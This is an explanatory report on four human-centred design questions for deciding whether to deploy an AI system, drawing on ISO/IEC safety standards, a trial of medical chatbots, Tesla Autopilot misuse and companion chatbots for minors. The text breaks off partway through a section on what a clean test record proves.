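# Four human-centred design questions for deciding whether to deploy an AI system: danger in expected use, unknown situations, human control and skill loss

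## What the four questions ask and where they come from

An organisation deploys an AI system when it puts the system to work on real tasks that affect its staff, its customers or the public. The person who decides whether to deploy the system often did not build it. They might be a hospital manager, or the owner of a small firm who has seen a good demonstration. A screening question is one that the decision-maker asks before deployment and whose answer can stop, limit or change the project.

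The four questions below draw on human-centred design, which means designing a system around the people who use it or are affected by it, including their tasks and limits, and testing it with them. Each question comes with an example of a system that fails it.

1. Is the system dangerous when people use it as they really will? Suppose a cooking assistant on a phone suggests ground almonds when the flour runs out. Its maker expects cooks to mention a guest's nut allergy. Some cooks will forget.

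2. What happens in situations nobody foresaw? Researchers at Google Health built a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in an early study it was about as accurate as specialists. Then clinics in Thailand adopted it. As CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* recounts (a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors), poor light spoiled photographs, the program rejected many of them, and patients waited in long queues whenever the internet slowed down.

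3. Can people take back control? In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a safety driver whose job was to take over. According to CIEHF, the driver was watching a television show on a phone, and the car gave no alert.

4. Will people lose skills they need? Rinta-Kahila (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose staff had lost skills to automation. Workers in that position may still have to answer for the results, yet they cannot step in when the software fails.

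The four questions combine concerns from human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how people and the other parts of a work system affect one another. They don't come from a single author or standard. Many of the concerns are older than today's AI, and Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, trace several of them to research on automation in the 1970s and 1980s.

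### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use three settled terms to describe danger: harm, hazard and risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define them in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity.

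The probability has three components: how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event then happens, and how far anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For the cooking assistant, the harm is an allergic reaction, which can be very severe. Its probability depends on how many cooks with allergic guests ask for a substitute, how often the assistant then suggests nuts, and whether the cook notices in time.

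Because of that last component, a screening for danger must also consider control and skill. Losing a skill is not itself a harm under the ISO/IEC definition, since nobody is injured when an accountant forgets how to do a calculation by hand. But the loss removes a chance to catch the next error, so it raises the risk from later failures. An override that works too slowly has the same effect. Some people would count the loss of skill as an injury to the worker in its own right, as the engineers Mike Cooley and Howard Rosenbrock did in an older tradition of human-centred technology, but the safety definition does not cover this.

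The public often takes "safe" to mean free of every hazard, which no product is. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They discourage using "safety" as a label and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". A screening team can therefore hardly ever truthfully answer "none" to the question about danger, but it can judge whether the risk exceeds what people accept in that setting. It can also judge how the risk compares with the baseline, meaning how well and how safely the work goes without the AI system. The answer goes out of date, and ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level when advances in technology or knowledge make a lower risk affordable.

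### Why human-centred design looks beyond the model

The international standard for human-centred design is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), usually called ISO 9241-210. ISO reviewed it in 2025 and left it unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards published its full text as an identical Indian standard, *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023).

The standard has six principles. Designers start from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings. They involve users throughout and let evaluation from the user's point of view drive the design. They work in repeated rounds, because nobody can specify in advance every detail of how people and computers will interact. They consider the whole experience of use, including training, support and long-term use. The design team includes people with different kinds of expertise.

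The definitions matter more for screening than the principles do, because they establish who and what to consider. A "user" is anyone who operates the system, works with its output or maintains it. The drafters chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to include people who never touch the system, such as a patient whose scan a program reads. An "interactive system" can include services and people as well as hardware and software. Usability is always defined for specified users with specified goals in a specified context, which covers the social and organisational environment as well as the physical one. No one can therefore call a model usable in general, because the same model can suit one clinic and fail in another.

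ISO 9241-210 also covers how to divide work between people and machines. It says that automating whatever the technology can do and leaving the rest to people is likely to produce an ineffective design, and that the tasks left to people should form a meaningful whole. It describes a common planning failure in which a team sets out to build a fully automated system but ends up with one that needs a great deal of human attention.

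CIEHF consider an intensive-care infusion pump that calculates and adjusts drug doses by itself. An engineer can test whether the pump keeps a patient's blood sugar in range, but testing the algorithm alone would miss how the pump changes nurses' work. It replaces the second nurse who used to double-check the dose, and nurses often use that check to teach and to discuss the case. The pump might free nurses to spend more time with patients, or it might keep them busy supervising pumps away from the bedside. They may need to learn to tell whether the pump is working correctly, while their skill in giving medication fades.

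Developers often skip this wider look. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous machines, from hospital software to drones that inspect mines. Only one, a study of an AI program for emergency calls at the Welsh Ambulance Service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Another team had trained a neural network to predict how drivers would take over from an automated car, and called its framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues dispute that label. They welcome algorithms that serve a human need, but argue that work focused entirely on the algorithm is not human-centred. All 22 projects came from a single research programme, and the reviewers applied their own definition, so the count cannot be generalised to industry as a whole. Still, the programme existed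 to study safety assurance, so one would expect its projects to pay more attention to working conditions than an ordinary software project would.

ISO 9241-210 also has limits as a basis for screening. It states that it does not cover health or safety in detail, and the checklist in its annex helps a team show that it followed the process. A team could follow every step and still build a system that nobody should deploy. The four questions therefore combine the broad scope of human-centred design with the safety guide's measure of danger.

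### From tools to systems that act

ISO 9241-210's example products include vending machines, mobile phones and digital television, which respond when a person presses something. ISO's later technical report, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), or ISO/TR 9241-810, also addresses robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. It covers robots and vehicles, buildings that sense and adjust to the people inside them, software agents that act without active input from a user, and conflicts between the behaviours of several such systems when they meet.

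European standards bodies adopted the report unchanged as CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). According to its introduction, earlier standards in the series were all based on a paradigm of "tool use", and the new systems need another one. The new systems behave probabilistically, so the same input can produce different results. They also connect to one another, and people may come to work with them as teammates.

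The drafters compare using an AI system to sharing a task with another person. Two people working together need to know how to notice that their cooperation has broken down, how to interpret each other's odd behaviour, and what safe state they can fall back on. Two of the four screening questions depend on the same concerns when a machine replaces one of the people. These concerns don't arise with a hammer, but a system that acts can meet a situation its makers never considered and carry on regardless, so someone has to notice and step in. The work also needs a fallback, meaning a safe state or manual procedure to use when the system fails or somebody switches it off.

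The report describes its focus as "issues not answers" and leaves solutions to later standards. Jonathan Earthy, who chaired the ISO subcommittee behind it, summarised the issues in a set of slides, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*. The slides list what can result when developers ignore ergonomics: a bad experience for users and others affected, safety lapses through error, delay and rule-breaking, harmful social effects, a dysfunctional workplace, unrealised benefits, and rejection of the system. A separate grid covers requirements for safe behaviour. For the interaction between a person and a system, it includes acceptable delay and who has the authority to decide or override. For society, it includes loss of control and accountability.

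The other main source is Sujan and colleagues' eight principles, which come from the CIEHF white paper, to which more than 30 people contributed. The principles cover situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), workload, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), explanation and trust, teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships between people, and ethical issues. The table shows which items contributed to each question.

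| Screening question | Items from Earthy | Principles from Sujan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in expected use | Error, delay and rule-breaking that compromise safety | Automation bias; workload |
| Unknown situations | Transparency when several systems interact | Situation awareness; explanation and trust |
| Human control | Acceptable delay; authority to decide or override; loss of control | Situation awareness; teamwork, including handover from AI to person |
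| Skill loss | Training and the management of change | Training, with chances to practise and retain skills |

The items could be sorted differently, since workload, for example, affects control as much as danger. The row on unknown situations has the least support because neither list has a separate heading for the unforeseen. Guardrails from the human-factors profession fill that gap. NRC's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, for example, lists AI's inability to handle many unforeseen situations among the first limits. No row covers the principle about relationships, so a hospital system could pass all four questions even if it left patients seeing much less of their nurses.

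### What a screening can decide

A screening is for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, while design guidelines are advice to developers on how to build one well. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* lists guidelines that physicians, developers and policymakers in the Netherlands drew up in 2025, including starting from real clinical needs and safeguarding autonomy and trust. This advice is useful to a team that is still developing a system, but it gives a hospital no basis for refusing a finished product.

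A performance test measures how often a system is right. Any screening of an AI system should include the result, because more errors create more chances of harm, but the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which a program classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did when the images resembled its training data. Its performance dropped significantly on other images. The eye-screening program also scored well, but the Thai clinics could not use the score to decide what to do with a patient whose photograph the program rejected.

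A screening can end in one of four ways, and those clinics can illustrate all of them.

- Deploy. The clinic has good light and a steady connection, staff know what to do with a rejected photograph, and the remaining risk is tolerable and no worse than the baseline.
- Deploy within limits. The clinic uses the program only under stated conditions, for instance in a darkened room with a tested connection, and sends every other patient to a human reader. Such conditions are the system's operating limits.
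- Redesign. Human readers could assess some of the photographs that the program rejected, so the developer might change how the program handles a poor image, or build in a route to a specialist. The clinic then screens the new version from the start.
- Decline. The clinic cannot provide the conditions, or its existing eye checks already work better.

The choice between limits and redesign is often the hardest, and ISO/IEC offer a rule for it. Designers should first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The order matters because guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. A limit that the system enforces, such as a program that will not start without a working connection, therefore deserves more confidence than an instruction in the manual. If users'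 only protection from serious harm is an instruction in the manual, the system should be redesigned.

Deciding not to deploy is also a normal result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook for managing AI risk. Its chapter on the decision to proceed, *Manage*, warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task and describes formally weighing risks against benefits as standard practice. In the framework behind the playbook, which is under revision, NIST also includes costs in the weighing and asks for the views of a broad set of interested parties. For the clinics, that would mean nurses and patients as well as the buyer.

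The European Commission's expert group on AI named seven requirements for trustworthy systems, which Sujan and colleagues reproduce: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The four questions deal mainly with the first two. A program that sorts job applications could injure nobody, cope with unusual CVs, and let recruiters overrule it and keep practising their own judgement, yet still reject more women than men with the same record. It could also leak the applications. An organisation therefore needs separate questions about fairness and privacy that can stop the project just as these four can.

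Accountability is more closely related to the four questions, because a person who can override a system may also have to answer for what it does. Sujan and colleagues warn that if hospitals hold clinicians responsible for every incident involving AI unless they can prove otherwise, clinicians may become less willing to trust and accept it.

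## Is the system dangerous when used as people will really use it?

People rarely use a product only as its maker planned. They skip the instructions or use it for jobs it wasn't designed to do. Safety standards have separate names for these kinds of use, and a screening team needs to know them because a supplier may have assessed some kinds and left out others.

### Intended use, misuse and mistakes

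The ISO/IEC guide defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, use that matches what people generally understand the product to be for. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has nearly the same definition of misuse. ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute, adds that both professionals and lay people can misuse a product, deliberately or by accident.

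IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the usability standard also known as IEC 62366-1, defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The user may never notice it. A use error can come from a poor match between the person, the interface, the task and the surroundings, and IEC counts it as part of "normal use". A malfunction of the device is not a use error. With AI the two often occur together, as when a program suggests the wrong dose and a nurse gives it without noticing the mistake. A screening team should record both because they need different remedies.

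The IEC uses "abnormal use" only for intentional acts or omissions that go against normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably do more to control through the interface. Its examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberately ignoring safety information. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they are distracting.

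Manufacturers have an interest in classing inconvenient user behaviour as abnormal, and IEC limits how far they can do so. A manufacturer that relies on a warning must first establish that the intended users can perceive and understand it, and that it helps them use the device correctly where they will use it. Even when the use really is abnormal, the manufacturer must still consider protections outside the interface.

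The cooking assistant can illustrate all four terms.

| Kind of use | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Follows the maker's information | A cook lists the guests' allergies and asks for a substitute for flour |
| Use error | An act or omission with an unintended result | The cook forgets to list the nut allergy |
| Foreseeable misuse | Unintended by the maker but predictable | A parent plans meals for a child with kidney disease |
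| Abnormal use | Deliberate, and beyond the maker's reasonable control | Someone ignores a clear allergy warning in order to make a guest ill |

Expected use covers the first three rows, but the term has no settled meaning. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, by KAN, a German body that deals with safety in standards, uses "expected use" for what EU machinery law calls foreseeable misuse. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to reconcile the vocabulary in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). They list five phrases in EU legislation for roughly the same idea, and conclude that "reasonably foreseeable use" may or may not include misuse, depending on the product and the law. A supplier can therefore truthfully say it assessed all foreseeable use even if it left out misuse, so the buyer should ask whether misuse was included.

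CEN and CENELEC also distinguish misuse in good faith from abuse in bad faith. Most product standards, other than security standards, can ignore abuse. They recommend predicting misuse from experience with similar products, accident reports and knowledge of ordinary human behaviour.

The EU's AI Act turns these ideas into law. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, a system's intended purpose depends on its promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. A company therefore cannot advertise a chatbot as a health adviser and describe it in the manual as entertainment. Unlike the older definitions, the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, an assistant that reads a customer's email may receive text written by another company's program.

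The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must also consider how much knowledge and training they can expect the deploying organisation to have, and whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. These duties cover only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A danger that comes from a clinic's staffing may fall outside them, so the clinic has to look for it itself.

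### The arithmetic of risk

Suppose a hospital group wants to deploy a program that answers patients' questions about their medicines. All the figures here are invented. Patients ask 200,000 questions a year, and the program gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 2,000 wrong answers. Patients or pharmacists catch 60% of those, leaving 800. Of the 800, 5% lead to harm:

200,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) × 0.05 = 40 harms a year

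That is one harm for every 5,000 questions. The factors quantify the ISO/IEC guide's components of probability, and the last two together cover the chance to avoid the harm.

The error rate is the number that a designer can change most directly, with a better model or by having the program refuse questions it handles badly. Halving it halves the harms to 20. A designer can also estimate it before launch by running test questions. The share of errors that people catch is much harder to know, because it depends on who is reading the answer and how busy they are, and teams usually guess it. The guess matters a great deal:

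| Share of wrong answers caught | Harms a year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 30% | 70 |
| 0% | 100 |

The error rate and the share of errors caught can also fall together. People who find a program nearly always right tend to check it less, which is part of automation bias. If a better program halves the error rate to 0.5% but the share caught drops from 60% to 20%, the hospital again has 800 missed errors and 40 harms, so the program it paid for is more accurate but no safer.

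The 5% is often a guess too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people put incomplete questions to ChatGPT, as someone diagnosing themselves might. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The experimenters did not measure how often such answers led to a real misdiagnosis or a delay in treatment. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied much more on what participants said they intended to do than on what they did.

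A single multiplication also counts all errors equally, though they may cluster where they do the most damage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The service did worst at the extremes of urgency, and in 52% of the emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that needs an emergency department. An average error rate would hide this pattern. A screening team should do the sum separately for minor and severe harms, so that 40 rashes are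 not counted the same as 40 deaths.

The formula does not account for failures in which the program gives a right answer but the user does not take it in.

### What a test score leaves out

Researchers at Oxford measured this failure in a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating software behind chatbots. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

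Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly, then repeated the trial with another LLM simulating the patient.

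| | Model alone | Simulated patient with model | Real person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at working out what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

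Users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when working alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which about a third were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

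Tests without real users were a poor guide to how well people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Results from the simulated patients only weakly predicted which courses of action real people would choose, and did not predict which conditions they would name.

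The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened, its scenarios covered common conditions, and its models date from 2024. Newer models do much better on tests. For example, EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing-exam questions. The 35% may well be out of date as an estimate of what people achieve with a current chatbot. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so most of the loss came from the conversation. A higher exam score would not by itself fix that, though a model that asks better questions might.

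The American Academy of Family Physicians takes the same view. In its *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the reviewer concludes that chatbots must get much better at drawing out facts that patients don't know are relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related argument that most tests start with a case somebody has already put in order, while doctors have always had to do that themselves by taking a history. In a classic study of outpatients, the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

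Researchers disagree about how much testing can do without real people. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) uses simulated patients who reveal information over up to 20 exchanges. On 60 difficult cases, trainee doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, nearly double the models' rate, and some models stopped asking questions too soon. The paper recommends using such simulations as a filter before expensive human studies. That seems reasonable for rejecting weak systems, but passing them is a poor reason to approve a system, given how badly the simulated patients in Oxford predicted the real ones.

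Evidence from ordinary conditions is starting to appear. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people with an upcoming medical appointment used an AI agent in the Google Health App to prepare for it. They chose their goals, talked to the agent in their own words and received a summary. Unlike the participants in the Oxford trial, they were real patients with their own concerns. However, the three groups differed only in the instructions the researchers gave the agent, so the study can show which instructions work best but not whether patients would have managed as well without an agent. Preparing for a visit is also less dangerous than deciding whether to make one, since a doctor will see the patient anyway.

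A deployer can collect evidence like this on a small scale. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept a diary while they sought care. The researchers asked for transcripts of each day's chatbot conversations, the reasons for them, and what the patient then discussed with a human doctor. A few weeks of such diaries from a pilot would give the hospital group a better estimate than a meeting could of how many wrong answers people catch. For safety-critical systems, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* calls for tests in realistic conditions with representative users, including distracted or inattentive ones.

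### Driver assistance used as self-driving

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, with instructions to pay attention and be ready to take over. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 users for a 2023 study, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander or took their hands off the wheel, and there were accounts of people sleeping or hanging weights on the wheel so that the sensor would register hands.

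These behaviours belong in different rows of the table above. Mind-wandering is an ordinary lapse and a use error. Someone who turns on Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, believing it will cope, is misusing it in good faith. The weights are harder to classify. Hanging one is deliberate and breaks the instructions, but IEC's definition of abnormal use also requires that the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of control through the interface. A camera that watches the driver's eyes is one such means, so as long as a maker could reasonably add one, the weights remain the maker's problem as well as the driver's.

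The interviews show what drivers do but not how often, because the participants were not a random sample of owners. A screening team could use the interviews to list hazards, but would need data from the cars to estimate how often each one occurs.

In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and looked down for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

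The verdict shows that a warning in the manual may not protect a maker when drivers predictably ignore it, though one verdict does not establish how dangerous a product is overall. HFES go further than the jury and want developers to bear liability for how their AI systems perform, because users often cannot tell when a system has reached its limits. The opposing argument is that a driver who looks away from the road has made a choice, and that drivers may take less care if somebody else pays. Splitting the blame, as the jury did, gives both makers and drivers a reason to be careful.

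The product's name matters too. A screening team that borrowed the AI Act's definition of intended purpose would have to consider the name "Full Self-Driving" as well as the manual, although cars mostly come under separate EU rules. By that definition, some of what Tesla's critics call misuse is close to the use the name describes.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters, and in the United States it accepted users aged 13 and over. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued, and in late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

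A 14-year-old who talked to a character for hours was within the company's own age limit and using the product as intended. If the families are right, that intended use was dangerous. Younger children who lied about their age were misusing the service, but their misuse was predictable, and ISO/IEC explicitly include children's behaviour in what a supplier should foresee.

The arithmetic from the hospital example also fits badly here because it counts wrong answers, and a companion chatbot may never give one that a reviewer would mark as wrong. Each message can be harmless while the user's attachment grows over weeks. A screening team would do better to count people than messages, by asking how many users are minors, how many of those use the service heavily, and how many of the heavy users come to harm. ISO/IEC allow for this, noting that safety can include long-term consequences for health.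 The number harmed is very hard to estimate. Lonely teenagers may use the chatbot more because they are lonely, so a link between heavy use and distress does not prove that the chatbot caused the distress.

A common safeguard is a message that directs a user in crisis to a helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that these messages appeared unpredictably in ChatGPT Health. They appeared more often when a patient with suicidal thoughts described no specific method than when the patient described one, although a specific plan usually means greater danger. ChatGPT Health is a different product, but a team that intends to rely on such messages should test them first. If the age check works, keeping minors out of open-ended chat is a stronger measure because it changes the design.

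### Dangerous compared with what?

The hospital group now estimates that the program would cause 40 harms a year and has to decide whether that is too many. It could set a ceiling in advance, say 20 harms a year, and reject any system that exceeds it. Or it could compare the program with current practice. Suppose that pharmacists answer the same 200,000 questions today and get 1.5% of them wrong, and that the same shares of wrong answers are caught and cause harm as with the program. The pharmacists' errors would then cause 60 harms a year. The group would reject the program under the ceiling, even though it would cause 20 fewer harms a year than current practice.

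HFES says a safety-critical AI system should be at least as safe as manual operation, including when the system fails and a person must take over. A system that operates alone should match experienced, unimpaired people. Article 9 comes closer to setting a maximum level of risk. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and the article does not mention present practice. ISO/IEC's concept of tolerable risk depends on the values of society and could fit either approach.

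The argument for comparing the program with the pharmacists is that a ceiling ignores the harm that happens without the program. If the hospital rejects the program because its 40 harms a year exceed the limit of 20, the pharmacists will go on harming 60 people a year, and 20 of those harms could have been avoided. A ceiling on total harms also penalises widely used programs, because twice as many patients will mean twice as many harms even if each patient is just as safe. Stating the limit as a rate, such as one harm in 10,000 questions, fixes this second problem but still ignores the harm that happens without the program.

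Comparison also has weaknesses. Few organisations have measured their baseline, and an optimistic guess about the new system can easily be wrong by more than the real difference between the two. If patients catch only 30% of the program's errors, it causes 70 harms, and the pharmacists were safer although they made more mistakes. The choice of baseline can also decide the answer. In the Oxford trial the alternative was mostly internet search, and compared with that, the chatbots made people's choice of action neither safer nor more dangerous. A health service that wanted to replace a nurse's telephone line with a chatbot would need to compare the chatbot with the nurse. A poor baseline also makes a poor system look acceptable. Only 43% of responses in the trial gave the right course of action, so a chatbot could match internet search and still leave most people with the wrong plan.

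A comparison of totals also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose 150,000 of the hospital's questions come from fluent English speakers and 50,000 from people writing in a second language, and the program misunderstands the second group more often.

| | Harms with pharmacists | Harms with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 45 | 10 |
| Second-language speakers | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

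Total harms fall by a third, but harms to second-language speakers double. If the hospital strictly compared totals, it would approve the program, and second-language speakers would suffer more harm so that other patients could suffer less. If it applied a strict ceiling on harm, it would reject the program, and fluent speakers would go on suffering harms it could have prevented. Neither group has agreed to this, and neither have people who don't use the system. The woman who died in Florida, for example, had not bought a Tesla or accepted its terms.

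The better approach is to compare total harm and also set limits on harms that an average would hide. The hospital could require that the program cause fewer harms than the pharmacists overall, that no group of patients end up worse off than today, and that severe harms stay below a fixed rate whatever the benefits elsewhere. The program in this example would fail the second condition. If the hospital can reliably identify fluent speakers, it could still use the program for them and keep the pharmacists for everyone else.

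For companion chatbots, the ceiling should carry more weight because nobody knows what the baseline is. Depending on the teenager, the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, another app or an evening alone. A company cannot show that its product is safer without knowing what it replaces.

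## What happens in situations nobody foresaw?

The hospital group could estimate 40 harms a year because it knew what kind of error to count, so the estimate leaves out situations that nobody in the group thought of. For example, a manufacturer might recall a common heart drug one evening, and thousands of worried patients might ask the program about it before its developers hear the news. A screening team cannot list every such situation in advance, but it can learn a good deal about how the system will behave in one.

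### What "unknown" can mean

A situation may be unknown to the designers, in which case no requirement or test covers it. Or the designers may know the situation well, but the system fails to recognise it. For example, developers may know that a new medicine can have nearly the same name as an old one, yet the program answers about the old one. Sometimes only the user is surprised. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard now known as ISO 21448, gives the example of a driver who thinks a driving function is on when it is off.

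Each problem needs a different remedy. Designers who failed to foresee a situation should consult more people and test more widely. A system that fails to recognise a situation needs better sensors, better data or a check for unfamiliar inputs. Users who are caught by surprise need a clearer display or more training.

A screening team should also distinguish edge cases from changes in the data and from attacks. An edge case is a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers planned and tested for, such as a patient who takes 19 medicines. A change in the data is lasting and may affect everyone. If the hospital opens a children's ward, questions about children's doses are no longer rare, and last year's error rate no longer applies. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail, so a weakness that ordinary patients would hit once in a million questions can cause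 a failure every time the attacker uses it. ISO's draft leaves attacks to separate security standards, and a screening team needs a separate security test for them.

Inputs within the operating limits can also be unfamiliar. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classifies conditions outside the operating limits as known dangers and inputs unlike the training data as unknown dangers. For example, snow is a known danger for a car whose maker has excluded it from the operating limits, while an odd vehicle on a permitted street in good weather may be an unknown danger.

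### How ISO 21448 sorts situations

A car can be dangerous even when every part is working. Its camera and software may have no faults, but the designers may never have taught it to read an uncommon road sign. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when there is no fault, because the specification has a gap or the technology isn't good enough.

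The standard sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about the situation and whether it makes the car behave hazardously. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) sets out the goals for the hazardous situations. The examples in this table are invented.

| Situation | Example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
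| Known, not hazardous | The car stops at a red light | Keep it working |
| Known, hazardous | Low sun blinds the camera | Assess the risk and change the design until it is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous | The car misreads a type of trailer that nobody tested | Search for such cases and show statistically that the remaining risk is low |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The car passes a carnival float safely | Nothing, unless a test happens to reveal it |

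When a test reveals an unknown hazard, the hazard becomes a known one, and the developers can then fix it. Repeating this shrinks the unknown hazardous group, but the common hazards turn up first and the rare ones remain. Suppose a car has 10 unknown hazards that each occur once in 10,000 miles, and 1,000 that each occur once in 100 million miles. A million miles of testing will almost certainly reveal all 10 of the common hazards, but only about 10 of the 1,000 rare ones. If the developers fix everything they find, then:

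| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown hazards | 1,010 | About 990 |
| Average distance between encounters with one | About 1,000 miles | About 100,000 miles |

The car is now about a hundred times safer in this respect, though 98% of its unknown hazards remain. This is why, as Reichenbächer and colleagues point out, the size of each group in the standard's diagram represents the number of situations, not their risk. Finding half of the remaining hazards would take about 69 million more miles, and fixing a hazard can introduce a new one.

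The developers of a real car don't know the numbers in this example. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test situations, notes that ISO 21448 offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous situations there are. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the aim of the standard's predecessor was to reduce unknown hazards as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". A supplier that claims to have eliminated unknown hazards is therefore claiming more than the standard requires and more than anyone could verify.

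The draft also excludes deliberate abuse, such as using a fake hand to fool a sensor on the steering wheel. Under the IEC definition in the previous section, the maker can still be responsible for such tricks. A buyer should therefore not take compliance with ISO 21448 as evidence that the maker has dealt with them.

### What a clean record proves

Developers often support a claim of safety with a number of trials in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much this proves. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

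(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

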